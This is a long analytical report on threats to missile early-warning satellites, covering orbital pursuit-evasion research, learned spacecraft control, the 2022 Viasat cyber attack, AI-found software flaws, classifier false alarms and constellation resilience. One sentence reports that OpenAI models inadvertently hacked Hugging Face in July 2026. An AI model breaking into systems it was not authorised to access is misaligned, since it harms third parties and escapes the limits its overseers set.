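Here x is the craft's height above the moving point, y is its distance ahead along the orbit and z is its distance to the side. One dot means speed and two dots mean acceleration. n is the angle the point moves through around its orbit each second, and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the accelerations from the thrusters. The terms in n make steering counter-intuitive. A craft that fires its engine to speed up rises into a higher, slower orbit and ends up behind.

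Each craft is limited by how fast its thrusters can accelerate it and by its delta-v budget, the total change in speed its fuel allows. The pursuer and evader compete over a quantity called the payoff. In *Convex Pursuit–Evasion Games for Spacecraft Proximity Operations on Circular and Elliptical Orbits* (Iskender, 2026), the payoff is the distance between the craft at a fixed final time, which the pursuer tries to reduce and the evader tries to increase. In *Adversarial Pursuits in Cislunar Space* (Fotiadis, Rommel and colleagues, 2025), a satellite near the Moon tries to get away from a jammer, and the payoff also penalises the satellite for using fuel and straying from its orbit. A warning satellite faces the same trade-off, since an attacker may be content to drive it off its station or make it run out of fuel.

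The classical method, the theory of differential games, works backwards from the end. Let V(s, t) be the final distance if the craft are in state s (their positions and velocities) at time t and both play perfectly from then on. At the final time, V is simply the distance between them. Earlier, it satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation:

−∂V/∂t = min over u, max over w, of ∇V · f(s, u, w)

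The function f gives the rate at which the state changes when the pursuer applies thrust u and the evader applies thrust w. At every moment, the pursuer picks the thrust that lowers V fastest and the evader picks the one that raises it fastest. When a solution exists, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

A computer usually solves this equation on a grid, which soon becomes too large. With 100 values for each variable, a four-variable game in a plane needs 100 million grid points. A game in three dimensions has at least six variables, so it needs at least a trillion points, and every extra pursuer adds more.

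Iskender avoids the grid without using machine learning. The method calculates the entire region each craft could reach by the deadline. If the target can get to a point far enough outside the pursuer's region, it can escape whatever the pursuer does. This test correctly separated captures from escapes in all 200 simulated trials, and the program produced a strategy for both sides in about 25 milliseconds. The pursuer always had the stronger thrusters, yet it caught the target in only five of ten representative engagements. The claim that split-second guidance needs AI therefore holds only if AI outperforms conventional software that is already this fast.

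### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, usually a neural network, that takes in what a spacecraft knows about itself and its opponent and puts out a thrust command. Training takes place in simulation. The policy starts with more or less random commands, and after each step the simulator awards a score, for instance for closing the distance, with deductions for fuel. The training program then adjusts the network so that commands that led to high scores become more likely, and it repeats this over millions of steps. It is looking for the policy with the highest expected value of

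r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the scores at successive steps, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes early scores count for more than late ones.

Training a network is slow, but it is finished before the network is used in flight. The trained network can then respond in a fraction of a second, even in games too complex to solve exactly. However, it is not guaranteed to respond sensibly to an opponent unlike those in its training. Researchers reduce this risk by varying the simulated spacecraft's mass, starting position and sensor errors from one run to the next.

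Mehlman and Falco apply the method to a defender. Their "mouse" satellite has no sensor that can detect the approaching "cat". It relies on friendly satellites in lower orbits to intercept the cat's radio signals and estimate its position. Mehlman and Falco trained the policy in simulation to keep the mouse away from the cat while saving fuel and staying near its original orbit. They then compared it with standard collision-avoidance methods on real tracking data. The system works only if the cat transmits and its beam passes over the receivers, so an attacker who knew about it could load the cat's orders in advance and keep it silent.

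Some impressive results in this field come from simulations of unrealistic spacecraft. Lu and colleagues describe a pursuit program that caught its target faster and with less fuel than the methods it was compared with. The simulated thrusters could accelerate the craft by up to 2.5 metres per second every second, about a quarter of Earth's gravity and far more than most satellites can manage. One of the conventional methods also had a different thrust limit, so its results are not directly comparable.

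### When does better planning change the outcome?

Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer (2026) ran a much more systematic test in *Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games*, published in October. They simulated two spacecraft, a pursuer and an evader, 300 metres apart in low Earth orbit, and gave the pursuer half an hour to come within 10 metres of the evader. The pursuer could accelerate at 0.01 metres per second squared and had a delta-v budget of 5 metres per second. They tested 90 combinations of evader thrust and fuel, set above or below the pursuer's, and ran 128 encounters for each.

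The simple policies in the test were standard rules that steered by the opponent's current position and speed. The advanced policies were planners that, before each step, simulated many possible sequences of burns against a forecast of the opponent's behaviour and acted on the most promising ones. Eddy and colleagues did not train any of these policies, so their results show the value of looking ahead but not what learning would add.

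Against five of the six kinds of evader, switching from the best simple policy to the best planner changed the pursuer's chance of success by ten percentage points or more in at most 15 of the 90 combinations. The ratio of the two fuel budgets decided most encounters. When both sides had unlimited fuel, the outcome depended on thrust instead. The best pursuer then caught every fleeing evader with weaker thrusters than its own and none with equal or stronger ones. Planning mattered most when the two sides were closely matched. The gap was largest when the evader had slightly stronger thrusters but only three-quarters of the pursuer's fuel. The planner caught that evader 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the best simple policy.

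The result was very different in a second game, in which a guard protects a third craft that doesn't manoeuvre. The attacker starts a kilometre from the protected craft and tries to get within 50 metres of it. The guard starts 200 metres from the protected craft and tries to intercept the attacker. Against the four most dangerous kinds of attacker, the best planner raised the guard's success by at least ten points in 56 to 74 of the 90 combinations. When the attacker also used a planner and both sides had equal thrust and fuel, the best simple guard stopped 1 per cent of attacks and the best planner stopped 83 per cent. More fuel did not help the simple guards, which missed because they steered by the attacker's present motion and did not anticipate where it was going.

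All these figures are for cases in which each side knows exactly where the other is. When Eddy and colleagues gave the craft in the chase imperfect sensors, planning could do worse than a simple interception rule. In one closely matched case, an average error of 3.5 metres in the pursuer's position estimate cut the planner's success rate from 84 per cent to 5 per cent, while the simple rule's stayed near 30 per cent. They did not repeat the guarding game with imperfect sensors, so the large benefit of planning in that game may be smaller in practice.

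Seizing a fleeing satellite is much harder than ramming or shooting it, because a craft with a robotic arm has to match its target's speed before it can take hold. When Eddy and colleagues counted a capture only if the pursuer matched the evader's speed to within half a metre per second, no policy caught more than 9 per cent of fleeing evaders in the same closely matched chase.

Early-warning satellites mostly orbit far higher than the craft in these simulations. In GEO, the orbital rate n is about 15 times smaller, so the terms in n are about 15 times weaker and those in n² more than 200 times weaker. Two nearby craft therefore move relative to each other almost as they would in empty space. A clever policy has less to gain from orbital dynamics, so fuel and thrust probably matter at least as much in GEO as they did in the tests.

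### What has flown

Lu and colleagues classified 189 of the 203 papers they reviewed as relying mainly on simulations or on tests that fit no other category. Only three papers reported learned control in orbit, and two of those described the same experiment.

The US Naval Research Laboratory tested a control policy trained by reinforcement learning inside the International Space Station on 27 May 2025, using a cube-shaped, fan-propelled robot called Astrobee. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the flight, and *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the training carried over to orbit. The robot completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes, including undocking, turns and short straight moves.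 Its first attempt to redock failed, possibly because it had misjudged its position. Onboard software detected the error and returned control to the standard controller, which held the robot still. An operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. In simulations before the flight, the learned policy had been less accurate than the standard controller.

The other test took place on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg German satellite orbiting at about 520 km. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) report in *LeLaR* that a policy trained entirely in simulation turned the satellite to a chosen orientation seven times in a row on 17 December 2025. Each turn took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, and all seven ended within one degree on each axis. The satellite's usual controller achieved that accuracy in three of seven turns, though its designers had not tried to make it especially accurate.

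The policy also coped with faults that its training had not included. The spinning wheels that turn the satellite sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after starting. A separate program monitored the wheels and would have switched the policy off if they had spun too fast. The network took up about 105 kilobytes and needed 38 milliseconds for each decision on a very low-powered processor, so computing power is not a major obstacle to onboard control.

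Neither experiment changed a spacecraft's orbit or involved an opponent. Conventional software has gone further in one respect. Chapin and colleagues point to the Mission Extension Vehicle, a commercial servicing craft that can dock autonomously with communications satellites to extend their lives, though those satellites do not manoeuvre to evade it. Armed forces may have tested more in secret, and it is not publicly known how much of the Chinese "dogfighting" in low Earth orbit was automatic.

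### Language models as pilots

Language models have flown spacecraft only in games. In the Kerbal Space Program Differential Games, a competition MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed around a video game with fairly realistic orbital mechanics, entrants write software that chases another spacecraft. *Visual Language Models as Operator Agents in the Space Domain* (2025) lists four kinds of opponent: one that coasts, one that makes short random burns when the pursuer is near, one that flees at full thrust, and one that accelerates steadily along its orbit.

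*Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025) describes competition entries in which a language model, either GPT-3.5 or a version of LLaMA, steered a spacecraft pursuing a target. Software converted the positions and speeds of both craft into text, and the model replied with a direction for each thruster. The models were bad at arithmetic with large numbers, so ordinary code first calculated which way the pursuer was moving relative to its target. A worked example in the prompt showed the model how to reason from that to a command. The entries came second in two successive competitions and were the only top-placed entries that did not use traditional optimisation.

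Those models are several generations old, and current ones would make fewer mistakes. But a large language model that takes seconds to answer is still a poor choice for the final moments of an approach, because a small network or a conventional solver can respond in milliseconds. It would probably be more useful beforehand, for designing and testing the steering software.

### Several spacecraft at once

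An attacker using spacecraft in GEO would have to disable several satellites at nearly the same time to blind the United States. If the targets don't dodge, the attacking craft need only a shared timetable and accurate clocks. Machine-learned coordination would help if the targets did dodge, or if the attacking craft lost contact with the ground and had to divide the work among themselves.

Researchers often train teams of spacecraft with information about every craft, then make each craft act only on what it can observe. Lu and colleagues describe simulated chases between swarms, using a policy that can handle teams of different sizes. Its good results were limited to ratios of pursuers to evaders similar to those in training. In a formation-flying study with real hardware, eight test vehicles floated on cushions of air in a laboratory, but they followed paths calculated in advance, so the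 experiment did not show that learned coordination works outside a simulation.

### Fuel, sensors and missing data

Software can find the route that needs the least delta-v, or total change in speed, for a given deadline, but a fast route will still need more than a slow one. A satellite in GEO has to change its speed by nearly 3 metres per second to start drifting by one degree a day, and by the same amount to stop. Travelling 30 degrees at that rate takes a month and uses just under 6 metres per second of delta-v. Covering the same distance in three days takes about 57 metres per second, roughly what a typical satellite uses in a year to hold its position. Eddy and colleagues found a similar trade-off at close range, where planning a slower interception of a coasting target cut the average delta-v from 3.2 metres per second to 1.0.

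A policy also needs the other craft's position as an input. Ground tracking is accurate enough to bring two spacecraft near each other, but the public updates come hours apart, and the situation can change a lot between them. Closer in, a craft depends on its own cameras or radar, which have a limited range and can lose the target.

Real-world experience may be the scarcest resource for training an AI policy. No state has physically attacked another's satellite, so there are no records of real engagements to train on. Even data on ordinary behaviour is hard to collect. Liu and colleagues reviewed more than 74 historical incidents for their test, but they included only two scenarios of routine station-keeping and one of an orbit transfer because clear real examples were so scarce. A policy trained against simulated opponents may fail against a real one, which is a serious risk for an attacker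 who has to disable several satellites at the first attempt.

### Which side gains more?

AI's clearest benefit to the defender is extra time to move, because software can detect an approach sooner or start the escape without waiting for commands from the ground. That time makes a large difference because a satellite that accelerates steadily moves a distance of ½at², where a is its acceleration and t the time available. At the 0.01 metres per second squared used in Eddy and colleagues' simulations, a satellite could move 72 metres with two minutes' notice and more than a kilometre with eight. A shift of a few kilometres would barely change what a sensor in GEO can see, though firing the thrusters might interrupt its observations. The attacker can follow, but must first detect the move and have enough fuel left after the approach.

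A defender who reacts quickly by dodging every suspicious spacecraft that comes near will soon use up the satellite's fuel, and an adversary could deliberately cause this by making harmless approaches. Reducing false alarms would help, and ordinary machine learning has already been shown to do so.

AI could also help a government work out who had attacked it. After a satellite failed, software could compare the tracks of everything nearby and quickly identify any craft that had been close enough to cause the damage. A language model could also take past behaviour and official statements into account. But proximity does not prove that a craft caused the damage, and the test by Liu and colleagues does not show that models can judge intentions reliably enough for a government to act on their judgments.

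AI helps an attacker mainly by letting fewer people run more spacecraft and by letting those craft keep operating without a radio link. But most of a surprise attack in GEO is slow positioning that human planners can already manage.

On the public evidence, AI helps a well-prepared defender somewhat more than it helps an attacker. The strongest support for this comes from the guarding game, which applies only if the satellite has a guard. The public record doesn't show whether any early-warning satellite has one, though the weapons in orbit that the United States disclosed in September 2026 could include some guards. An unguarded warning satellite is in a much weaker position. Its fuel is meant to hold it on station for many years, while an attacker can build a lighter craft with stronger thrusters and a full tank. If that craft gets close, it could probably win with conventional guidance,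 and a better autopilot on the warning satellite would seldom change the result.

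## Could AI help blind or fool the warning system without touching a satellite?

An attacker who cannot get a weapon near a warning satellite could instead attack the equipment that controls it and handles its data. Cutting off the data would blind the system. Fooling it is harder, because officers would check a false attack against the raw data and radar, and hiding a real attack means suppressing evidence from several sensors at once. AI has made it much easier to find flaws in ordinary software, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used it to get into a nuclear warning network.

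### From the sensor to the screen

A warning satellite radios its infrared data to a ground station, where computers pick out possible launches and estimate where the missiles are heading. The results go over secure lines to command centres, where officers see them on displays. Controllers send instructions back to the satellite over a command link to point the sensor, correct the orbit and load new software.

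Anyone with a transmitter can interfere with the radio links. A signal from GEO is very faint after 36,000 km, and a jammer near the receiving antenna can drown it out. Directional antennas and signals spread over many frequencies make jamming harder. The data come back when the jamming stops. A forged command could do more lasting harm, so operators encrypt the command link, and the satellite checks that each command comes from someone with the right key.

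Russian analysts writing for Carnegie, a US think tank, in 2017 thought nuclear command systems were probably safe from cyber attack because they are isolated and heavily protected. They considered the radio links to early-warning satellites more vulnerable, and warned that someone could use them to create a false warning. They doubted that a great power would try this, since it might start a nuclear war, and thought terrorists or a rogue state were more likely to. They said secrecy made it impossible to be specific, so their judgments are informed guesses.

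Ground stations and command centres are at known addresses and need power and data lines. Hays notes that many important US sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, so one coordinated attack or natural disaster could affect several of them. If a ground station fails, its satellite still works, and the owner can recover the data if another station is in view and has the right equipment.

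Software is the hardest part to assess from outside. According to Hays, the older analogue equipment in the US system is less exposed to modern cyber attacks, but the risk is growing where engineers connect it to newer digital parts. The Space Force is building a new ground system, FORGE, for the satellites that will replace SBIRS. FORGE should make it easier to combine data from many sources, but it also has more software and connections to defend. Displays can also fail without an attack, as they did in 1980 because of a faulty chip.

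### The Viasat attack of 2022

The best-documented cyber attack on a satellite network took place on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine. It targeted the network of KA-SAT, a satellite in GEO that supplied broadband to homes and businesses across Europe and to some Ukrainian military sites. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. From there, the intruder sent many modems at once genuine management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect.

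The attack cut off tens of thousands of modems, including most of those active in Ukraine, and large numbers of them dropped off the network in about 45 minutes. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. About a fifth of the wind turbines that the company Enercon operated in Germany lost their remote control link. But Viasat found no sign that the attack had damaged the satellite or its supporting ground infrastructure. Government customers that Viasat managed directly and users of its other networks kept their service.

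Outside experts dispute part of this account. Viasat describes a flood of malicious traffic from some of the modems that kept others offline. Nine months after the attack, Gregory Falco of Johns Hopkins University told the journalist Andrea Valentino that there was no empirical evidence for the flood. Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher in Spain, took apart one of the attacked modems and found its memory full of garbage data. He suspected that any flood was a distraction while the attacker wiped the modems. Viasat and these experts agree on how the intruder got in, and that one management network gave access to all those modems.

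On 10 May 2022, Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia for the cyberattack on Viasat's KA-SAT network, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Russia denies that it carries out offensive cyber operations.

A nuclear warning network should be much harder to attack this way. It has a few terminals in guarded buildings, while Viasat had tens of thousands in customers' homes. Hays adds that SBIRS has gone through nuclear certification, a formal process meant to ensure that a system does exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. Radars would also keep working if the satellite network failed.

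Some of these weaknesses could still exist in a military network. A contractor, Skylogic, ran the ground side of KA-SAT for Viasat, and the remote-access device was at Skylogic's headquarters in Turin. Santamarta argued that no single point of entry should open up a whole network, and that KA-SAT had too few internal barriers. Contractors build and maintain military systems too, and any satellite operator needs some central means of sending commands. A warning network also has far less time to recover. Viasat took several days to stabilise its service fully. Large numbers of modems dropped off over about 45 minutes, and a missile can fly from Russia to the United States in less time than that.

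### AI that finds software flaws

AI models can now do much of the work of breaking into ordinary computer systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released in 2026, can find and exploit software flaws on its own. On 1 September, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI's published safety framework had reserved that level for models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company at first limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers.

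In July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The Hugging Face incident suggests that the warning was not just marketing, although some of the signatories sell security products.

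None of this shows that an AI model could get into an isolated military system. A model finds flaws most easily in software that it can read or run, and it learns from failed attempts. The software in a warning network is secret, and an outsider cannot test attacks on it unnoticed. An attacker would first have to steal a copy or build an imitation, and then get malicious code onto a network with no connection to the internet. AI doesn't remove that last step, which may take a human agent, a careless employee or a tampered component.

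Isolation has failed before, however. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. Military networks also use commercial operating systems and network equipment, so a flaw that an AI model finds in a commercial product is also present in the military's copy. AI is therefore most likely to help by reducing the work of preparing an attack, including attacking contractors and searching for flaws in standard components. A network's owner who discovers an intruder may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

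### Proofs, patches and encrypted links

The defender can use the same models, and because it owns the source code, it can search for flaws before the software goes into service, while an attacker has to work from whatever it can steal. In their open letter, the companies also say that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

AI can also help prove that software is free of certain flaws. A formal proof covers every possible input, not just the ones someone tested. An engineer states a property, such as that the program never writes outside its allotted memory, and another program checks each step of the argument that the property always holds. Such proofs used to take specialists years, but AI models can now write many of them.

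A proof establishes only the property it states. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that machine-checked proofs are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem, and that checking the wording often takes human experts. A proof that a ground station's software never crashes would not show that it can recognise a missile, or that a contractor has set up the remote access properly.

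An AI model may write a patch for a software flaw in minutes, but a nuclear-certified system has to behave predictably, so operators will want to test any change before they install it. Until the patch is installed, an attacker who knows about the flaw can still use it. Skipping the tests would also be dangerous, because a faulty patch could cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

Recent discoveries in cryptography are relevant to the command link. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Three days earlier, the NSA (2026), which is responsible for protecting US government communications, had told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which the weaknesses do not affect. Britain's cyber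 security agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

Nobody has publicly named the algorithms or linked them to any satellite. If a warning satellite relies on one of them, an attacker might eventually be able to read its data or forge its commands. Encryption is also harder to replace in orbit than on the ground, because controllers can change it by radio only if the designers allowed for that, and they cannot replace a chip on a satellite launched in 2011.

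### Sorting launches from the background

Computers have helped to distinguish launches from background heat since the early DSP satellites, which recognised missile plumes automatically. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, explain that automated systems in nuclear operations have traditionally followed rules written by experts. A rule for a warning satellite might classify a hot point as a possible missile if it brightens, climbs and accelerates in a certain way. Such rules work well in predictable conditions but often work badly in conditions their writers did not foresee.

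Engineers train a machine-learning classifier on correctly labeled recordings of rocket launches, fires, sunlit clouds and other hot or bright things. The training program adjusts the classifier until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The classifier then scores each new signal by how closely it resembles a launch, and reports a launch if the score passes a threshold.

Hays describes work on using AI to distinguish real threats from false ones such as space debris and reflected sunlight. The US Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. The United States has not decided to use AI at critical points in nuclear decisions. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, promised Congress that a human would stay "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a President's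 decision to use nuclear weapons.

A classifier can report a launch that did not happen (a false positive) or miss one that did (a false negative). As in detecting manoeuvres, moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. Better sensors or training can reduce both, but for any given classifier someone has to decide which error is worse.

A DSP satellite swept the Earth about every ten seconds, or 3.2 million times a year. A classifier that wrongly reported a launch on one sweep in a million would still produce about three false alarms a year for each satellite. Requiring consistent detections over several sweeps removes most random errors, but sunlight on a cloud can look like a launch for many sweeps, as it did in 1983.

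A full-scale attack would be hard to miss, because a classifier that overlooked one missile in ten would still detect hundreds. A single missile launched from a submarine would be easier to miss. A false report of one launch is unlikely to convince anyone that a nuclear war has begun, so the dangerous false alarm is one in which the classifier reports many launches at once.

### How believable is an alarm?

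Because nuclear attacks are so rare, most reports of one will be false even if the system is very good. Let A be the chance of a real attack in a given period, assuming the system would detect it, and F the expected number of false attack reports in the same period. The chance that a report is real is then roughly

A / (A + F)

Suppose the chance of an attack (A) is 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary year, and the system produces a false attack report once every ten years, which makes the yearly rate of false reports (F) 0.1. Only about 1 report in 100 is then real. Now suppose that, in a crisis, officials think there is a 5 per cent chance of an attack this week. A is now 0.05 and F for one week is about 0.002, so the same report is about 96 per cent likely to be real.

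These numbers are invented, but they show how much the result depends on what officials already believe, which no classifier can measure. The calculation also assumes that false reports are no more frequent in a crisis than in peacetime. An adversary who wanted to create a false alarm, or to cause several so that officers would distrust the system, would probably act in a crisis, and the peacetime error rate would then be a poor guide.

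### Testing for an attack that has never happened

Engineers have plenty of data on single launches, because countries often test missiles and launch space rockets. Iran's missile strikes in 2024 added real examples of large salvoes. But nobody has a recording of a large nuclear attack, so engineers have to train and test the classifier partly on simulated attacks. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists shortcomings in training data among the technical problems that could raise nuclear risk. This is a judgement based on existing research and two expert workshops, not a measurement.

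It would also take a very long time to show that false attack reports are rare. If they occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below λ, engineers need about 3/λ years without a false report, or about 300 years for a rate of one per century. They can shorten this by running a new classifier on old recordings from many satellites, but different satellites may have recorded the same clouds and sun, so their data may not be independent, and older sensors produced different data.

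Deception undermines even a very long test, because the test measures how the classifier performs on signals like those it included, and a deceiver looks for different ones. Horowitz and colleagues note that people can craft inputs that make a neural network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that no complete solution was known. An attacker could also tamper with the training data so that the network learned the wrong patterns from the start.

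Both kinds of deception are harder against a warning satellite than in a laboratory. An attacker usually needs the network itself, or a good imitation of it, to craft a misleading input. The attacker would then have to create the right pattern of infrared light for a sensor 36,000 km away, or get into the data stream and change the signal. Tampering with secret training data would probably require an insider. The risk is real, but its size is unclear because there are no public tests on actual warning data.

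The requirement for two kinds of sensor protects against many of these errors. Suppose the satellites and the radars each produce three false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. If the causes are unrelated, both will give a false alarm at the same time about once in 2,900 years. That protection would shrink if one AI program interpreted both sets of data, as in some proposals for combining sensors, because a single error in the program could make the satellites and the radars appear to agree.

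People can also stop judging the evidence independently of the machine. Horowitz and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement, and Hays argues that human oversight often fails under time pressure. An officer with a few minutes to decide may simply accept the classifier's answer. But AI could also help if it organised the evidence faster and left the officer more time to question it. Which effect would be stronger depends on training and on whether the display shows the raw signal and the reasons for the classification, or only a verdict.

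### One flaw in every satellite

Satellites of the same design usually run much the same software and take their instructions from the same control centre, so a single flaw or bad command could affect all of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and having more satellites of the same design does not protect against it.

If each of n satellites fails independently with probability p, the chance that they all fail is pⁿ. Adding a shared cause that disables all of them with probability c changes this to

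c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If each of six satellites has an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, the chance of losing all six is one in a million. A shared flaw with a 1 per cent chance of disabling them all raises the total to about 1 per cent. Having 60 satellites instead of six would barely change that.

Operators have accidentally disrupted whole constellations without damaging the satellites. In April 2014, ground controllers uploaded bad data to GLONASS, Russia's navigation constellation, and its satellites broadcast wrong positions for about 11 hours. On 24 July 2025, Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation of more than 7,000 satellites, went down around the world for about two and a half hours. SpaceX blamed software that ran its core network. Neither SpaceX nor the Russian government reported an attack. A warning constellation could also fail by sending wrong data or none.

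Operators can limit the damage by loading new software onto one satellite first, keeping the previous version ready, and restricting how many satellites one control centre can command at a time. A second ground system with independently written software would protect against more kinds of flaw, but it would be expensive and might repeat some of the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

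The United States lost some of this variety when it retired its last DSP satellites, whose sensors were older than those on SBIRS and designed differently. Its radars still provide warning that does not depend on the satellites' software. But the command centres receive both satellite and radar reports, so a flaw in the equipment there could affect both.

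## How far does spreading sensors over many satellites protect warning?

Extra satellites help a lot against weapons that destroy one satellite at a time, but they give little protection against a software flaw that all the satellites share. A proliferated constellation is a network of dozens to thousands of smaller satellites that share one task. The United States plans to spread missile warning over a large constellation in LEO and a smaller one in medium orbits, and to keep a few large satellites in higher orbits. As of 9 October 2026, it had not launched any operational warning satellites for either new constellation, so estimates of the protection they will give are based mostly on geometry and arithmetic.

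### How many satellites does it take to watch the Earth?

A satellite at height h can see the ground out to a circle where its line of sight just grazes the surface. Let θ be the angle, measured at the Earth's centre, between the point directly below the satellite and the edge of that circle. Then cos θ = R/(R + h), where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. The area inside the circle is (1 − cos θ)/2 of the Earth's surface, which simplifies to

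f = h / (2(R + h))

A satellite in GEO can see about 42 per cent of the Earth's surface, and one at 1,000 km about 7 per cent. Covering the whole Earth from 1,000 km would take at least 15 satellites even if the circles they see didn't overlap. More are needed in practice, because the circles must overlap to leave no gaps and the satellites keep moving. One arrangement that covers the whole Earth at all times uses 32 satellites, in four rings of eight that pass over the poles.

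A sensor also works poorly near the edge of its circle, where its line of sight passes through more air and cloud. If each satellite covers only the places from which it would appear at least 10 degrees above the horizon, its share of the Earth falls to about 3.5 per cent, and the same kind of arrangement needs 60 satellites, in five rings of twelve.

Following a missile takes more satellites than detecting its launch. Several satellites have to observe the same object from different angles to plot its path in three dimensions, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (January 2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. A constellation that does this everywhere could easily need 100 satellites or more.

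Low orbits have advantages that partly make up for the need for more satellites. A missile plume directly below a satellite at 1,000 km appears about 1,300 times as bright as it would from GEO, so a smaller and cheaper sensor can detect it. A sensor that close may also be able to follow a hypersonic glide vehicle after its booster has burned out, because the air heats the vehicle as it flies. But a satellite in LEO moves so quickly over the ground that it can observe a given place for only about ten minutes, and it has to pick out a faint moving target against clouds and warm ground that are also moving across the image.

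### The arithmetic of shooting them down

Suppose a warning layer has four satellites in GEO, and each of an attacker's shots has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires once at each satellite, the chance of destroying all four is 0.7⁴, or 0.24. Firing twice at each raises it to 0.69, and firing three times at each, twelve shots in total, raises it to 0.90.

The attacker may not need to destroy every satellite. If the layer needs three of its four satellites to work, two hits are enough to disable it, and four shots will produce at least two hits 92 per cent of the time.

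A layer of 100 satellites that needs 70 to work properly stops doing so once an attacker destroys 31. If each shot has a 70 per cent chance of success, that takes about 44 shots on average, or about 52 for an attacker who wants to be 95 per cent sure. An attacker with only ten interceptors could ruin the small layer but would leave at least 90 satellites in the large one.

Each hit also removes only 1 per cent of the large layer, compared with a quarter of the small one, so a large constellation tends to lose capability gradually. The first losses would mostly shrink the area that two satellites can observe at once, making estimates of a missile's path less accurate. Further losses would open short gaps in detection.

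This calculation assumes that each weapon can destroy only one satellite, but a nuclear explosion in orbit could destroy several. It also assumes that an attack is equally likely to succeed in either orbit, but moving from GEO to LEO replaces a few hard-to-reach satellites with many that are much easier to reach. Keeping some satellites in both orbits is safer, because an attacker would then need two different kinds of weapon and might have to launch those aimed at GEO hours earlier.

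### A gap over one region

The threshold of 70 satellites overstates how much damage an attacker has to do, because at any moment most of the satellites are out of view of a given missile field. If each usefully covers 3.5 per cent of the Earth, only three or four out of 100 have the field in view on average. Destroying four takes about six shots and could leave the region without coverage from the LEO layer for a few minutes, even with the other 96 satellites still working.

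In a ring of twelve satellites at 1,000 km, one passes overhead about every nine minutes. If one is missing, a place directly under the ring loses that ring's coverage for about five minutes at a time. If two neighbours are missing, the gap is nearly 14 minutes. Other rings may fill part of it, especially at high latitudes, where the rings converge. But a missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes, so even a short gap could hide a launch from the LEO layer. According to GAO, the Pentagon describes missile warning as a "no-fail" mission and expects uninterrupted coverage.

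An attacker would find it hard to open such a gap unnoticed. Satellites in GEO would detect the interceptors' exhaust, and losing contact with several satellites over one country would itself cause alarm. This is another reason to keep the high satellites, which would still cover the region after the low ones were lost.

The owner can close a gap by moving the surviving satellites. If a ring of twelve loses one, the two satellites beside the gap have to shift by about 14 degrees to space the eleven survivors evenly. A satellite that moves 20 km higher or lower drifts about 20 degrees a day relative to its old position, so the repair would take around 16 hours and use about 20 metres per second of delta-v on each of those two satellites. That would restore even spacing in time to help in a long conventional war, but not during a nuclear attack that lasts half an hour.

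### The price of each shot

Large numbers protect a constellation better if an attacker has to spend more on destroying satellites than the owner spends on building them. In July 2026 the Space Development Agency (SDA), which buys the US Space Force's LEO satellites, ordered 36 more tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion (Dinner 2026, *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion*). The manufacturer L3Harris gets $955 million and Sierra Space $798 million (Wolfe 2026, *L3Harris and Sierra Space Receive $1.75B for SDA Tranche 3, Tracking Layer*). That comes to about $49 million per satellite.

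Launch adds relatively little to the cost. The Space Force's Space Systems Command is paying SpaceX $178.5 million for two flights that will carry "dozens" of tracking satellites. Even if the flights carry only 24, each satellite costs about $7 million to launch.

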